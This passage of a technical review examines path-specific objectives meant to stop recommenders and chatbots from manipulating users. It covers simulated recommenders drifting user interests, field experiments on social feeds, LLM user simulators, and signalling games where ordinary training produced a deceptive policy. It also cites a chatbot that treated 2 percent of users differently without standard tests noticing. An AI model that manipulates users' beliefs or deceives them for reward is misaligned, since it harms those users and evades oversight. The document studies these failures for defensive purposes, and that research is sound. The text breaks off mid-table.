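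The theorem still holds, because it describes a system that is optimal under a correct causal model, and if mood really causes the extra clicks, a model that attributes them to familiarity is wrong. But Armstrong and Gorman show that a system can make this mistake however much data it has from ordinary use, and that the mistake favours the same actions that were rewarded when the system was free to manipulate people. The proof therefore offers little reassurance about a system that has to learn its causal model from click records.

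The objection doesn't show that shared information always leads to manipulation. In the example, a platform could give randomly chosen users a calm summary of the story and measure how often they then click on an outrage article. If the rate stays at 0.3, familiarity is not the cause. For a real user state with thousands of aspects, a platform would need a great many such experiments. Carey and colleagues anticipated this problem in their warning about proxies, described earlier, and a later overview by Everitt and colleagues still lists as unresolved the question of when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another.

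### Hidden incentives and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had already found learners that pursued long-term gains their objective excluded. Their paper studies auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be desirable. If a system warns drivers of likely collisions and the drivers brake, its data will contain fewer collisions. A recommender that makes its users more predictable also changes its own data, but its designers did not want that change.

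Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and that it is hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Engineers commonly hide incentives to change users by training a system to maximise only its next reward. Krueger and colleagues tested whether these incentives stay hidden when engineers add a second layer of training.

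The second layer was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Even if each learner trains only for its next reward, its earlier actions help produce the rewards used to compare it with the others, so selection can favour learners whose actions increased their later rewards.

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous move:

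| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent with a one-step horizon should therefore always defect, which is the behaviour the designers want in this test. Cooperation represents agitating a user, since it lowers the present reward but raises a later one.

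The learners almost never cooperated without the selection step, but large populations often did once it was added, although each learner was still training only for its next reward. Cooperation was more common when selection happened more often, and it appeared even when selection followed every step, which a longer horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection copies cooperating agents because an agent that cooperates now was probably also cooperating a moment ago, and so is currently receiving the benefit.

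The researchers got a similar result from Q-learning without selection. With the discount factor set to zero, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when the agents were given a particular starting point, including one artificial memory of defecting; otherwise, they always learned to defect. Even so, the test shows that correlation alone can lead a learner to act on an incentive that its objective excludes, much as Armstrong and Gorman feared. A platform therefore can't be sure a recommender is short-sighted just because its engineers set the horizon to one step.

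Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step, on a fixed rotation. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This helps its competitor during selection, so the strategy no longer spreads.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating more than half the time.

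### A simulated recommender whose users drift anyway

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a level of loyalty $g$, which determines how often its members visit, and a list of interests $W$, which determines what they click on. When the recommender shows article type $a$ to user type $x$, two things change:

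$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+\alpha_1W_{x,a},\qquad W_{x,a}\leftarrow W_{x,a}+\alpha_2$$

The rates are $\alpha_1=0.03$ and $\alpha_2=0.003$. After each update, the simulation rescales that user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means a stronger interest in one topic weakens the others. Users who see topics they like come back more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see.

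The second rule has a large effect over time. A user type equally interested in all ten topics starts with an interest of about 0.32 in each. If the recommender showed that type the same topic 500 times, interest in it would rise to about 0.95, whatever the recommender's reason for showing it.

With population-based training, the recommenders were more accurate, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and within a few hundred steps almost all users were typically of one type. Better recommendations did not fully explain the extra drift. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below that level they caused less, so only fairly capable systems exploited the incentive.

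Context swapping did not reduce the drift here. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the user population diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy are no longer the best for another.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations per step and a selection round every ten steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The recommenders learned as usual, but the selection step ranked them by a path-specific score with users' interests as the delicate state. The experiment compared the three defaults described earlier: frozen interests, random recommendations and a simple rule for drift.

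All three defaults reduced the drift in users' interests by a similar amount compared with ordinary selection, though the one based on random recommendations did marginally better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 percent longer. User loyalty changed about as much as before, which was intended, since Farquhar and colleagues had not treated it as delicate.

Context swapping looked effective at first because moving the recommenders between populations slowed their learning, leaving them too inaccurate to change users much. Later it made them more accurate, apparently by keeping them from overfitting to a single population, and users' interests then drifted more.

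But the drift did not stop under any of the path-specific scores. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows people their favourite topics. The direction of the drift probably differs too. On average, random articles add the same amount to every interest, which should even out a person's tastes, while accurate recommendations make the strongest tastes stronger.

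The total drift therefore has at least three sources: recommending anything at all, recommending accurately, and the incentive to make users more predictable. A path-specific objective removes the incentive. In this simulation, it could reduce the drift caused by accurate recommendations only by making the recommendations worse.

Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that removing an incentive does not guarantee safety when users are unstable. The experiment doesn't show how unstable real people are, because the rule that makes users drift is an assumption of the simulation. It also measures only how far interests moved, not whether users were worse off. The ice-cream example had a second measure to check the result against, but this experiment had none because, as Farquhar and colleagues say, they don't know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

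### Whether real attitudes are stable

Field experiments that change people's feeds offer some evidence about stability. They can show whether different content changes people, regardless of why a feed selected it. An article that provokes outrage has the same effect on its reader whether the feed chose it to agitate them or because they were likely to click on it.

The best-known results suggest that political attitudes are quite stable. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In another experiment in the same project, researchers changed how much people saw from sources on their own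 political side and also found no effect on attitudes.

However, all the users who lost the algorithm had already been using it. If its main effects happen early and last, switching it off would change little. Gauthier and colleagues could test this on X because some users had been reading the chronological feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed their seven-week experiment, 1,206 had started on that feed, and the researchers randomly moved about half of those 1,206 to the algorithmic feed.

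The people who moved became slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index of political attitudes. (A standard deviation measures how much people in the sample typically differ from the average.) They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) did not change.

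Moving people in the opposite direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was gone. This suggests that the danger mentioned earlier is real, and that a system can change opinions through a list of followed accounts that the designer has classed as robust. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

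The experiment makes the null results on Meta's platforms weaker evidence for stability. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether also found some effects. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced support for Trump, although this result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment on X, which changed how much hostile political content people saw. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked a post as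 hostile if it had at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Each of these two groups had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
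| Warmth towards the other party, during the experiment | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, during the experiment | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, during the experiment | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The warmth and emotion scores all run from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth afterwards with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effects sound more certain than they are, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 in one group and from −4.79 to −0.17 in the other. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and the abstract gives the shift as two points in each direction.

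The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. But that survey asked about the past week on a five-point scale, so it might have missed small differences. The two experiments on X suggest that some parts of the user state are more stable than others. Moods respond to a feed within minutes, and opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, but party identification hardly moves. A designer who assumes that the whole user state is stable, or that all of it is unstable, will therefore be wrong about some parts.

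Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on people's sessions, reposts or likes from showing them more or fewer hostile posts, though the study could have missed a small effect. If hostility towards the other party has no effect on engagement, a feed that maximises engagement has no incentive to create it, and removing incentives would not prevent that hostility. The feed might still make people more hostile by showing them political posts, which in this study got more engagement than other posts.

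### What the field experiments leave open about persuasion

None of these experiments tested a system that had learned to change people's attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues applied one fixed rule to everyone in each group, and did not adjust it when a participant failed to respond. X's algorithm does adapt to individuals, but Gauthier and colleagues did not examine whether its training rewarded changes in their opinions. A system optimised to persuade could try different approaches on each person and keep whichever worked. We therefore can't treat the small average effects in these studies as an upper limit on what such a system could do.

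A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. A two-point average shift could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in twenty moved by forty. Piccardi and colleagues found no difference in effect between groups they had specified in advance, including supporters of the two parties. But vulnerable people may not share any trait that a survey records. In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat 2 percent of its simulated users differently from the rest, and standard tests did not detect it.

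The experiments were also short. Many people spend years on a platform, and seven weeks is not long enough to tell whether effects fade once people get used to a new feed or accumulate as they follow new accounts and see more of the same material.

A platform could measure how much influence comes from the incentive itself by randomly assigning people to two feeds, one trained for long-run engagement and the other on a path-specific objective, and comparing changes in their attitudes. A third group with a chronological feed would help show how much influence remains without the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated users, but no experiment described here has done so with real users.

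## Whether the objectives can be computed for real users

In the simulations described so far, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change, so they could work out exactly what a user would have been like under a different feed. To apply a path-specific objective to real people, a platform would need:

- a causal graph of the feed and its users
- a boundary between the delicate and the robust parts of the state
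- a measure of the delicate part
- a model of how the delicate part changes
- a default, and a way to work out what each user would have been like under it

### The graph and the boundary

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. A designer could draw one node for a user's political opinions, one for each issue, or one for each belief behind each opinion. The choice matters because the designer can cut only the arrows that are in the graph. If an article from last month affects today's clicks through a habit that the graph leaves out, the article still gets credit for those clicks. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states more generally that unbiased estimates of path-specific effects depend crucially on assumptions about the graph's structure.

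Where to draw the boundary is a moral question that more data cannot settle. Even after drawing it, the designer needs to know the current value of everything on the delicate side. The mathematics allows for a user state that the system cannot observe. The system then cannot compute its own score, but a designer who knows the hidden state can compute it for the system. Farquhar and colleagues could have done this for their simulated users, whose interests were numbers in a table, but nobody has such a table for real people's beliefs and moods.

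### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform therefore has to infer preferences from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues use a standard formula from economics. For two items that are equally common in the feed, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$ to the user, it gives

$$P(\text{choose item 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(v_1-v_2)}}$$

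where $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks the item they value more. Suppose someone picks the first item 73 percent of the time, which means that $\beta(v_1-v_2)$ is about 1. They may have a strong preference and choose carelessly ($\beta=1$ and a difference in value of 1), or have a weak preference and choose carefully ($\beta=4$ and a difference of 0.25). The choices are the same in both cases.

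Carroll and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the designer already knows the choice model. They considered learning it from the data together with how preferences change, but the usual algorithm for this requires preferences to change linearly and the designer to know how many hidden dimensions a user has. They expect neither condition to hold for real people.

They also tested what happens when the assumed choice model is wrong, by giving the network incorrect values of $\beta$ for different regions of the preference circle. Its estimates of users' next preferences remained close to those of an exact calculation that had full knowledge of how the users change. Larger errors in $\beta$ made both these estimates and the network's predictions of users' choices worse. The worse predictions can help a platform detect an inaccurate choice model, because it can compare predicted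 choices with real clicks but can't observe users' preferences directly.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices, so the check cannot distinguish between them. They did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, which they attribute to requiring the network to give its answers as a mixture of bell-shaped curves around the circle. That form suited the simulated users, but nobody knows what form would suit real users.

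Estimating a default for someone who has already used the platform is harder still. Carroll and colleagues do it in two stages. One network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and another uses that estimate to predict the preferences the user would have developed with a different recommender. These predictions were somewhat worse than the ordinary ones. Errors from the first stage carry over into the second, which also has to predict reactions to a recommender that did not produce the data. The method recovers the user's initial preferences but not other parts of their internal state, such as what they expected the feed to show them.

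The training data was also unusually favourable, because in half of the recorded sessions the recommender showed the same unselected mix of content as the random default 80 percent of the time. A platform whose users have only seen optimised feeds would have much less evidence about how people develop without them.

### Language models as simulated users

A platform could instead ask a language model to play the user and see how the simulated person develops under the default. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these simulations are not yet accurate enough. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers to questions. The best model closed about 40 percent of the gap between a uniform guess and the real distribution. Most closed less than 20 percent, and ten did worse than the uniform guess.

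Predicting changes of mind is closer to what a default requires. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

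Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the human posters, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with each other much more than with the humans, so averaging several models would probably not remove the error. The task is hard, since most people would also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction from a single post. But a platform that simulates a default has to make such predictions.

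Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave the models more information about each person. They recruited 391 people in Britain, who gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each participant using the person's demographic details, personality traits and real initial opinion. Five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction.

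The models' errors about individuals were still large. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but its prediction for a given person was off by 0.82 points on average. A path-specific objective compares each user with a version of the same user, so it needs accurate predictions for each person, and low average bias is not enough. The simulated opinions also changed more often than people's actual opinions did, but by smaller amounts, and the models mostly overestimated how many people would end up neutral. Newer and more capable models were not consistently better.

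When the models had to guess participants' initial opinions, they could not produce realistic changes. This is a serious problem for a default that covers many steps, because every step after the first starts from a simulated result. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift".

Simulated users are also too agreeable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real users averaged 1.18 out of 10 for sycophancy towards a chatbot, and simulated users averaged 3.41. Relative to the real conversations, the simulated ones varied least on emotional wellbeing, where a platform would most want to know about unusual users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. The chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, also used a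 language model as the user, so they are better evidence of which strategies training can discover than of how often real people would reward those strategies.

Part of the problem is that developers train most chatbots to be helpful assistants, and users behave differently. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tested models trained to write the user's side of conversations. These models varied their opening messages about as much as real users did and kept to their role when a conversation became ambiguous. This makes them better at imitating how people write, but it does not show that their opinions change as people's do.

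### A score that no experiment can reveal

Even a platform that solved all these problems and could run any experiment on its users might be unable to compute the path-specific score. Experiments show what happens when a feed takes an action, but the score can depend on how the same person would have responded to two different actions at the same moment.

The following invented example has four variables. A feed invites a user to subscribe to an angry newsletter, and the arrows are

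- invitation → subscription
- subscription → mood → clicks
- subscription → clicks

Subscribers become agitated and see an outrage article next. Everyone else stays calm and sees a neutral article. The click rates are the same as in the three-article feed. Calm users click on neutral articles at a rate of 0.5 and on outrage articles at 0.3, while agitated users click on neutral articles at 0.2 and on outrage articles at 0.9.

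The platform's usual invitation, which serves as the default, mentions the user's friends. The feed could instead send one that mentions politics. In experiments, each invitation persuades half the users to subscribe. Two different populations would produce this result. In an all-or-nothing population, half the users accept any invitation and the rest accept none. In a population of people like Alice and Bob from the first section, half subscribe only if the invitation mentions politics, and half only if it mentions friends.

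Mood is the delicate state, so the designer removes the arrow from subscription to mood. To score the politics invitation, the designer must then use two values for the subscription. The user's next article depends on whether they would subscribe after the politics invitation, while their mood depends on whether they would have subscribed after the friends invitation.

| Population | Type of user (half each) | Article under the politics invitation | Mood under the default | Click rate |
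|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Accepts any invitation | outrage | agitated | 0.9 |
| All-or-nothing | Accepts none | neutral | calm | 0.5 |
| Alice and Bob | Accepts politics only | outrage | calm | 0.3 |
| Alice and Bob | Accepts friends only | neutral | agitated | 0.2 |

The politics invitation therefore scores 0.7 in the all-or-nothing population and 0.25 in the population of Alices and Bobs. Showing no invitation scores 0.35 in both, because everyone gets a neutral article and half of them would have been agitated under the default. So the politics invitation is better than no invitation in the first population and worse in the second.

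The platform cannot find out by experiment which population it has. Both populations would give the same results if it randomised the invitations, signed people up without asking or calmed them down afterwards. Showing someone the friends invitation today and the politics invitation next week would help only if neither the first invitation nor anything else had changed the person in between.

### When the problem arises

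Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found the general rule in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Experiments cannot determine the effect of an action on an outcome along chosen paths if some variable $W$, other than the action itself, meets three conditions:

- An open path leads from the action to $W$.
- An open path leads from $W$ to the outcome.
- A blocked path also leads from $W$ to the outcome.

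If no variable meets all three conditions, experiments are enough, provided that each source of background noise affects only one variable. They call $W$, the subscription in the example, a "recanting witness" because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another, like a witness who changes their story. Their proof uses a graph of the same shape and two models that give the same results in every possible experiment, but the probability of a particular outcome along the chosen paths is 0 in one model and 1/6 in the other.

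Their medical example shows that a single arrow in a causal diagram can determine whether researchers can answer a question from experiments. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. They cannot answer this from experiments, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

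When Farquhar and colleagues restate the rule, they write that experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if there is "no" such variable. The "no" reverses the meaning and appears to be a slip, since they then give an example of such a variable in their own diagram, the robust state after the first action, $S_1$. This state affects later rewards directly, along a path the objective keeps, and through the user's later state, along a path the objective cuts.

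The problem does not arise for effects within a single time step, where no robust state comes between the action and the change in the user. Medical researchers have long been interested in these simpler effects, and *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) uses them to choose treatments for individual patients. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier work on optimising treatments this way covered only one time step.

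### Assumptions that restore an answer

In the newsletter example, the only missing number is the share of users who would accept both invitations. If that share is $q$, the politics invitation scores

$$0.25+0.9\,q,\qquad 0\le q\le 0.5$$

Computing the score requires an assumption about $q$. If a person's responses to the two invitations are independent, $q$ is 0.25 and the score is 0.475. If everyone who accepts the friends invitation would also accept the politics one, $q$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.7.

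A weaker assumption can still be enough to make a decision. If the platform is confident that at most 10 percent of users would accept only the politics invitation, then $q$ is at least 0.4 and the score is at least 0.61. The invitation is then better than no invitation, which scores 0.35, even though the exact score is unknown.

The difficulty also disappears in linear models, where the effects of different variables add up. If agitation changed the click rate by the same amount for every article, the two populations would have the same score. But in this example, agitation makes people click more on outrage and less on neutral articles. Some interaction of this kind seems likely in real feeds.

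In a simulator, the designer can run the same user twice with the same background noise and compare the two responses. The comparison is exact for the simulated user, but its accuracy for a real person depends on how well the simulator models that person.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces nested counterfactuals with questions that future randomised trials could test. The two approaches remain closely linked except when there is a recanting witness, so the interventionist approach does not make the multi-step score computable as Farquhar and colleagues define it.

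A designer can use an approximation. Most of Farquhar and colleagues' proposed defaults draw the user's state from a forecast. If the forecast is only that half of all users would be agitated, the politics invitation scores 0.475 in both populations, the same score it would get if the two responses were independent.

Freezing the user's mood at calm also gives a single answer, 0.4, because the mood no longer depends on any invitation. But the platform would need to know how often calm subscribers click on outrage. Every subscriber in this example is agitated, so the platform would first have to find a way to calm some of them.

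### Why a wrong estimate still removes the incentive

A bad estimate of the default does not bring back the incentive to change users, as long as the estimate does not depend on the system's choice. If a platform wrongly assumes that all its users are sad, the feed still has no incentive to make anyone sad or happy. The incentive would return if the platform updated its estimate using the user's reaction to an article the system chose, because the reaction depends on the article.

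But a wrong estimate can harm users. Suppose a user of the three-article feed is calm, but the designer's forecast gives a probability $p$ that they are agitated. An outrage article scores $0.3+0.6p$ and a neutral one scores $0.5-0.3p$, so the feed shows outrage if $p$ is above about 0.22. The feed then agitates a calm user as a side effect of the mistaken forecast. The forecast's accuracy therefore affects users, even though the proof about incentives does not require it to be accurate.

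### Computing cost and modelling cost

The calculation can take little computing time. The training time of Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender rose by less than 15 percent. The increase was small partly because the user state was a table of 100 numbers and the rule for updating it was a line of arithmetic. Carroll and colleagues trained each of their recommenders in under half an hour on a laptop.

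Carroll and colleagues could also train a network to predict the default preferences directly, without simulating any choices, because their random recommender always offers the same mix of content. A default that responds to what the user does would require many simulated histories. For a chatbot, 100 simulated conversations of ten exchanges each would mean 1,000 exchanges for one decision. The platform could reuse those conversations for every reply it was considering, since the default does not depend on which reply it picks.

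Building the model of the user is the larger burden. A platform would have to survey people about their moods and opinions and run long experiments with unoptimised feeds, which would probably reduce engagement somewhat. It would need to repeat this as its users and content changed. The model would also be dangerous to own, because a platform that can accurately predict how each article would change a person has most of what it needs to change people on purpose.

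### Conversation

All of these requirements are harder to meet for a chatbot, because changing what the user believes is often the purpose of a reply. Suppose someone asks whether they can safely take two medicines together, learns that they cannot, and asks what to take instead. The user asked the second question only because the first reply changed their beliefs, but the question is part of the transcript, which a designer would naturally put in the robust state. If beliefs are delicate, the designer has to score the second reply as if the user had received the default reply to the first question. If that default reply gave no information, the user might have repeated the first question or gone to a pharmacist.

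A real user's rating of the second reply is of little use because the user has already read the first. The designer would need to simulate both the conversation that would have happened and the rating the user would have given at the end.

Even if an objective treated factual beliefs as robust and political opinions as delicate, a chatbot rewarded for making users agree with it could still influence their opinions by choosing which facts to mention. For example, the news that a court has convicted a politician is a fact, and it changes what people think of the politician.

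The user also influences the chatbot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed an issue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Their opinions moved only 0.12 points more than those of people who read fixed statements, and the difference was not statistically significant. The position in the chatbot's replies moved by 1.2 points. A simulated default therefore has to capture how the person and the chatbot would have responded to each other.

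### Removing the incentive to deceive

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two small games in which one agent sends a signal and another acts on it. The paper says the signaller deceives the other agent if it intentionally causes that agent's decision and that agent has a false belief the signaller does not share. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Defining beliefs by behaviour avoids the problem of measuring them, but it works best when an agent has only a few possible actions.

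In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and another 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent does best by attacking only if the signaller retreats. An honest signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. A signaller that always defends, and so pretends to be strong when it is weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Ordinary training produced this deceptive policy.

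For the path-specific objective, Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signal to the opponent's decision. The signaller could then gain only from the action that suited its type, and learned the honest policy. Under Ward and colleagues' graphical criterion for intention, the signaller could no longer intend to cause the opponent's decision, so it could not deceive in this sense.

The second game is more like a conversation. The signaller knows a number (0, 1 or 2), and the other agent bets on what it is. The signaller usually gets its reward when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gets more if the other agent bets on the next number up. All of its reward depends on the other agent's bet, so when Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow, the signaller lost its incentive to tell the truth as well as its incentive to lie. Every signal was equally good, and it learned nothing.

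Sahbane and colleagues got better results with a method called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever it finds a better policy, a program checks every possible situation for deception, and training adopts the policy only if the program finds none. This produced the best honest policy in both games. They acknowledge that checking every situation may be impractical in larger problems, and that their games have only one step and an opponent whose policy is fixed. Because the games have only one step, the recanting witness does not arise in them.

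All the experiments with path-specific objectives described here used small simulated settings, and none of the papers reports training a system that real people use. The industry also seems to have done little of the groundwork. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that recommenders did not normally model users' preferences explicitly and relied instead on users' past clicks.

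## Which kinds of help the objectives discourage

Teachers, therapists and doctors are useful largely because they change people. An objective that does not reward a system for changing its user therefore discourages some of the help people want. A constraint that forbids changing the user discourages even more of that help.

### The three-article feed as a tutor

With new labels and the same numbers, the three-article feed becomes a tutoring program. A calm user becomes a beginner, and an agitated user becomes a skilled learner. Neutral articles become easy exercises, outrage articles become demanding lessons, and a click becomes a completed task. One demanding lesson, completed or not, makes the learner skilled from then on. The chances of completing a task are:

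| | Easy exercise | Demanding lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Skilled learner | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Beginners often give up on demanding lessons, while easy exercises bore skilled learners. An ordinary long-run optimiser sets three demanding lessons, which yield 2.1 expected completions and a skilled learner. A path-specific program that treats skill as the delicate state and easy exercises as the default scores every task as if the learner were still a beginner. It expects 1.5 completions from three easy exercises and 0.9 from three demanding lessons, so it sets the easy exercises. The learner remains a beginner, and the program makes the same choice in every later session. It would switch to demanding lessons if somebody else taught the learner, but it never builds that skill itself.

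The same behaviour looked like restraint when the change it avoided was agitation. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. The designer does, by choosing which parts of the user to label delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a complicated ethical decision". The program teaches if its designer labels skill robust, just as the news feed agitates its users if its designer labels mood robust.

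Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, whom an AI personal trainer can either nudge to exercise or leave alone. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Both examples use the same numbers, with nudges in Diana's case replacing conspiracy content in Bob's.

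Any rule that uses only the model's numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone will conclude that the rule gets one of them wrong. One possible fix is to add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the model. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits, but they doubt that designers could include every morally relevant detail. Their doubt seems right for systems trained on behaviour, since a record of clicks does not show whether the content was true or whether the person had long wanted to change.

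### Help that pays off later

In the tutoring example, the first demanding lesson lowers completions by 0.2 at that lesson and raises them by 0.4 at each later one. A path-specific objective counts the loss but not the gain. It therefore stops rewarding investment in a person, meaning an action that scores worse with the person as they are and improves the overall score only because they change.

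The path-specific objective still allows help that scores well immediately and changes the person incidentally. If beginners completed demanding lessons at a rate of 0.6, the path-specific program would assign those lessons, and the learner would become skilled as a side effect. Ordinary answers can also have such side effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) warns that AI responses can nudge people's convictions even when nobody intends it.

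A constraint would forbid even the demanding lesson that beginners enjoy, because the constraint requires the user to develop as they would have without the system. The next table applies both approaches to five kinds of help. It assumes that the system's reward depends on the user's immediate reactions, that the part of the user in question is delicate, and that the default is to do nothing.

| Kind of help | Path-specific objective | Constraint |
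|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Answers questions, but sets no hard work for the sake of later progress | No lesson may teach anything |
| Therapy | Offers comfort, but no unpleasant exercise that would reduce a fear later | The patient may not recover sooner than they would have alone |
| Correcting a patient's false belief | Corrects it only if the patient appreciates that immediately | The false belief must stay |
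| Broadening a listener's taste | Plays opera only to people likely to enjoy it now | No new taste may develop because of the system |
| Helping someone quit a habit | Hides tempting videos only if the person responds better to others now | The habit must run its natural course |

A better reward does not always solve the problem. Suppose a medical chatbot is rewarded for patients' health, and a patient wrongly believes that antibiotics will cure a cold. Telling the patient the truth improves their health only by changing what they believe. If beliefs are delicate, telling the truth scores no better than staying silent, and worse if it takes any effort. Sahbane and colleagues found this in their second signalling game, where removing the incentive to deceive also removed the incentive to be honest.

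The recommender has a little more freedom than the table shows. It may play one opera recording to find out whether a listener already likes opera, because what it learns goes into its own records, which are part of the robust state. The objective rewards it for discovering a taste but not for creating one. In practice, a platform may be unable to tell which has happened, since the listener could click on opera a second time in either case.

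Ordinary training would not produce all of this help either, because an ordinary optimiser helps people change only when the change brings it more reward. If skilled learners finished their course and left, a program rewarded for completed tasks would get more reward by keeping them as beginners. Similarly, an app that earns money from viewing time has little incentive to help anyone stop watching betting videos. Compared with ordinary training, the path-specific objective gives up only the help that would have raised the measured reward.

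### Which version of a person should judge

When a system can change what someone wants, the person before the change and the person after it may disagree about what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy $\pi^*$ is best by the standards of every version of the person that the system could bring about. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total value of policy $\pi$ by the standards of a person in state $\theta$, this means that no $\pi^*$ satisfies

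$$V_\theta(\pi^*)\ge V_\theta(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every reachable }\theta$$

Diana's situation is ambiguous because never nudging is the best policy for her tired self, while always nudging is best for her energised self.

A designer who still wants an objective has to choose whose values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices, including several from earlier sections. The table gives the best policy under each choice for Bob, for Diana, and for Derek, the reluctant poet, each starting in their original state.

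| Objective | Whose values count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
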